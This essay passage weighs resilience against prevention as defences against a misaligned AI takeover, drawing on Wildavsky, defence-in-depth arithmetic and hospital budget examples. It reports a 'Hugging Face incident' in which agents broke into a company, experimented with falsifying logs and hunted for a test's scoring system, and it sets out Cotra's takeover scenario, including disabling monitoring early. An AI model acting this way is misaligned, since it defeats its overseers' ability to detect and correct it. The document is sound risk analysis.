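Resilience does not usually aim to change an attacker's mind. Eichensehr (2025), in *Resilience for a Digital Age*, counts this among its advantages, because a country can strengthen its own systems without influencing its adversaries or knowing which threat is coming. Gruetzemacher claims that resilience would also deter a misaligned AI by making a takeover harder to plan and human countermeasures more believable.

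Suppose an AI values control at 100, continued cooperation with people at 20, and a failed attempt at 0. It would attack only if its chance of success were above 20%, so preparations that cut that chance from 30% to 10% would deter it. The threat of a shutdown also has to be credible, so people must be able to survive one.

An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, however, gains almost nothing by cooperating, so even an attack with a 10% chance of success is worth attempting. The AI most likely to act early is therefore also the hardest to deter. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems about to be replaced may take large risks.

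Deterrence could also redirect an attack instead of preventing it, just as better backups encouraged criminals to steal data. Gruetzemacher's claim rests on reasoning, not tests, and it assumes an AI that knows about the preparations and takes them into account. Such an AI would also see which losses the preparations do not cover.

### What the Hugging Face incident supports

Cotra wrote in late August 2026 that, compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In Cotra's scenario, agents would first keep a hidden operation running inside the AI company and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. They would then recruit newer models as the company handed over more of its work. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on these AI systems, which would let the agents seize physical power. Cotra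 expected frontier agents to be capable of running the hidden operation by about the end of February 2027.

The incident is good evidence that agents can take the early steps. Hundreds of them cooperated, broke into another company and experimented with falsifying their own logs. The incident also weakens the reply that a long route gives defenders many chances, because an intruder who disables the monitoring early removes the remaining ones. In the eight-step example, an intruder who disables it after two steps gets through 72% of the time instead of 27%.

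The incident is weak evidence that agents would choose irreversible targets. The agents used their control of Hugging Face's machines to look for information about a test's scoring system. Cotra notes that they were not trying hard to hide or to plan for the long term, but thinks they could easily have done both if they had had a different aim. That is a judgement about what similar agents might do, and "50%" is an impression of how far things have moved, not a probability or a measurement.

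### Wildavsky's case for coping afterwards

The disagreement over prevention and recovery is older than concern about AI agents. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by taking risks and learning from the errors, and that this usually works better than trying to prevent every harm. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky defined anticipation as control by a central mind that predicts and prevents dangers, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. Anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge.

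This rests on what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, that a whole system stays stable only if its parts face risks and adapt. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, reports that he preferred resilience even when people could predict a change but did not know what to do about it, or knew what to do but could not predict it. In those cases prevention might do more harm than good. A hospital's small breaches fit the rule well, since staff who have dealt with several will handle the next one better.

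Wildavsky made exceptions to this. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". They added that nightmares are potentially limitless, so a society could exhaust itself guarding against disasters that never come. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in the letter *Trial Without Error*, suggested guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, and warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond.

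Critics still thought *Searching for Safety* leaned too far towards recovery. Short called its assumptions questionable at best and dangerous at worst, and asked whether environmental damage might reach a point where recovery is impossible. Short also stressed that backups help only if they do not fail together with what they back up. Katzman (1988), in a review of the book, recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and resilience for unfamiliar ones, whose dangers are hard to foresee. This advice is hardest to apply to a technology like advanced AI, which is unfamiliar and may also be catastrophic.

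In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom rejected trial and error for threats that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, because nobody would be left able to learn from the mistake. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015), Baum found the risk and resilience approaches more evenly matched. People rarely know nothing about a threat, and Baum blamed failures on poor use of either approach.

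An intelligent attacker complicates Wildavsky's argument, which was mostly about hazards that do not choose their victims, such as chemicals and reactors. If an attacker prefers irreversible gains, the defender can list the likely targets, which makes the attack easier to predict in that respect than an accident. The defender still does not know when the attack will come or by what route. The concern that attackers will aim for the irreversible first therefore undermines the idea that their initiative matters little, but it strengthens the case for concentrating prevention on what cannot be replaced.

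### Multiplying the layers

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), combine prevention and recovery in one formula. A threat has to get past prevention to cause a catastrophe, past response to make the catastrophe global, and past resilience to kill everyone or stop the survivors from ever rebuilding. The probability of extinction from that threat is

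*p* = *c* · *g* · *e*

Here *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, their product *p* is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise defenders to ask which one they can halve the most times with the money they have. Since the cheapest improvements to each layer run out, a large budget should usually be split among all three.

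They make an exception for a layer of defence that has little chance of working. Once a large asteroid has struck, little could stop the damage from becoming global, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Theft of the psychiatric notes is similar, on a smaller scale.

The formula is always correct if *g* and *e* are the chances for threats that have already passed the earlier layers. It goes wrong when analysts estimate each layer separately and multiply the results as if they were independent. Suppose 2% of attacks come from an AI capable enough to defeat all three layers, and each layer independently stops about 92% of the rest. Measured separately, each layer lets through about 10% of attacks, and multiplying those rates gives 0.1% overall. But about 2% of attacks get through all three layers, roughly twenty times that estimate.

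Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they did not model interactions between layers. They also warn that a deliberate attacker, unlike an asteroid, can anticipate people's survival plans and act against them. Recovery plans for natural disasters may therefore be much less effective against an AI that has read them.

### Dividing ten units of prevention

Suppose a hospital has ten units of money to protect its appointment calendar and its psychiatric notes. Without protection, an intruder is certain to breach both. Each unit spent on a system halves the chance of a breach there. Losing the calendar costs 5, and losing the notes costs 1,000. An even split gives an expected loss of

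5/2⁵ + 1,000/2⁵ ≈ 31

With one unit on the calendar and nine on the notes, it is

5/2¹ + 1,000/2⁹ ≈ 4.5

Spending all ten units on the notes is slightly worse, at about 6, because it leaves the calendar unprotected. The best split leaves roughly the same expected loss on each system, so an attacker gains little by choosing one over the other.

This assumes that the hospital knows which system would be worse to lose. If it is wrong, concentrating its spending is disastrous, because most of the money goes to the wrong system.

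| Units on the "cheap" system | Units on the "costly" system | Expected loss if the hospital is right | Expected loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 125 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 500 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 1,000 |

The split of one and nine beats the even split only if the hospital's chance of being wrong is below about 5%. If that chance is 10%, the best split in the table is three and seven, with an expected loss of about 20. So Wildavsky's doubts about foresight are a reason to concentrate protection less, but not to spread it evenly.

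### Whether relying on recovery weakens prevention

Good backups can make people careless. Suppose the hospital backs up its calendar so well that the harm from losing it falls from 5 to 1. With one unit of prevention on the calendar and nine on the notes, the expected loss falls from 4.5 to 2.5. If the hospital then becomes confident enough in its backups to cut one of the nine units, the expected loss rises to 4.4, erasing almost all the benefit. If it cuts two, the expected loss rises to 8.3, more than the 4.5 it faced without backups.

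Katzman describes a similar effect as the purpose of insurance and limited companies, which reduce each person's losses so that people together can take more risks. It is less clear whether safety measures generally have this effect. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had made drivers less careful, enough to offset the lives saved. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths, and found no significant sign that drivers became more reckless.

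Evidence from computer security is thinner. The gap Veeam found between confidence and actual recovery could lead people to spend too little on prevention, but the survey did not measure this. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after a repair that did not hold, but one case cannot show how common this is.

The same concern applies to whole countries. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries that recover well from AI accidents could overtake those that develop advanced AI first, because they would keep more of its benefits. Jackson mainly considers accidents well below the scale of a national catastrophe, which countries can still learn from. But a country that trusted its ability to recover might also deploy AI in more places, including its power grid and armed forces, which would give a misaligned system more ways to make gains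 that nobody could reverse.
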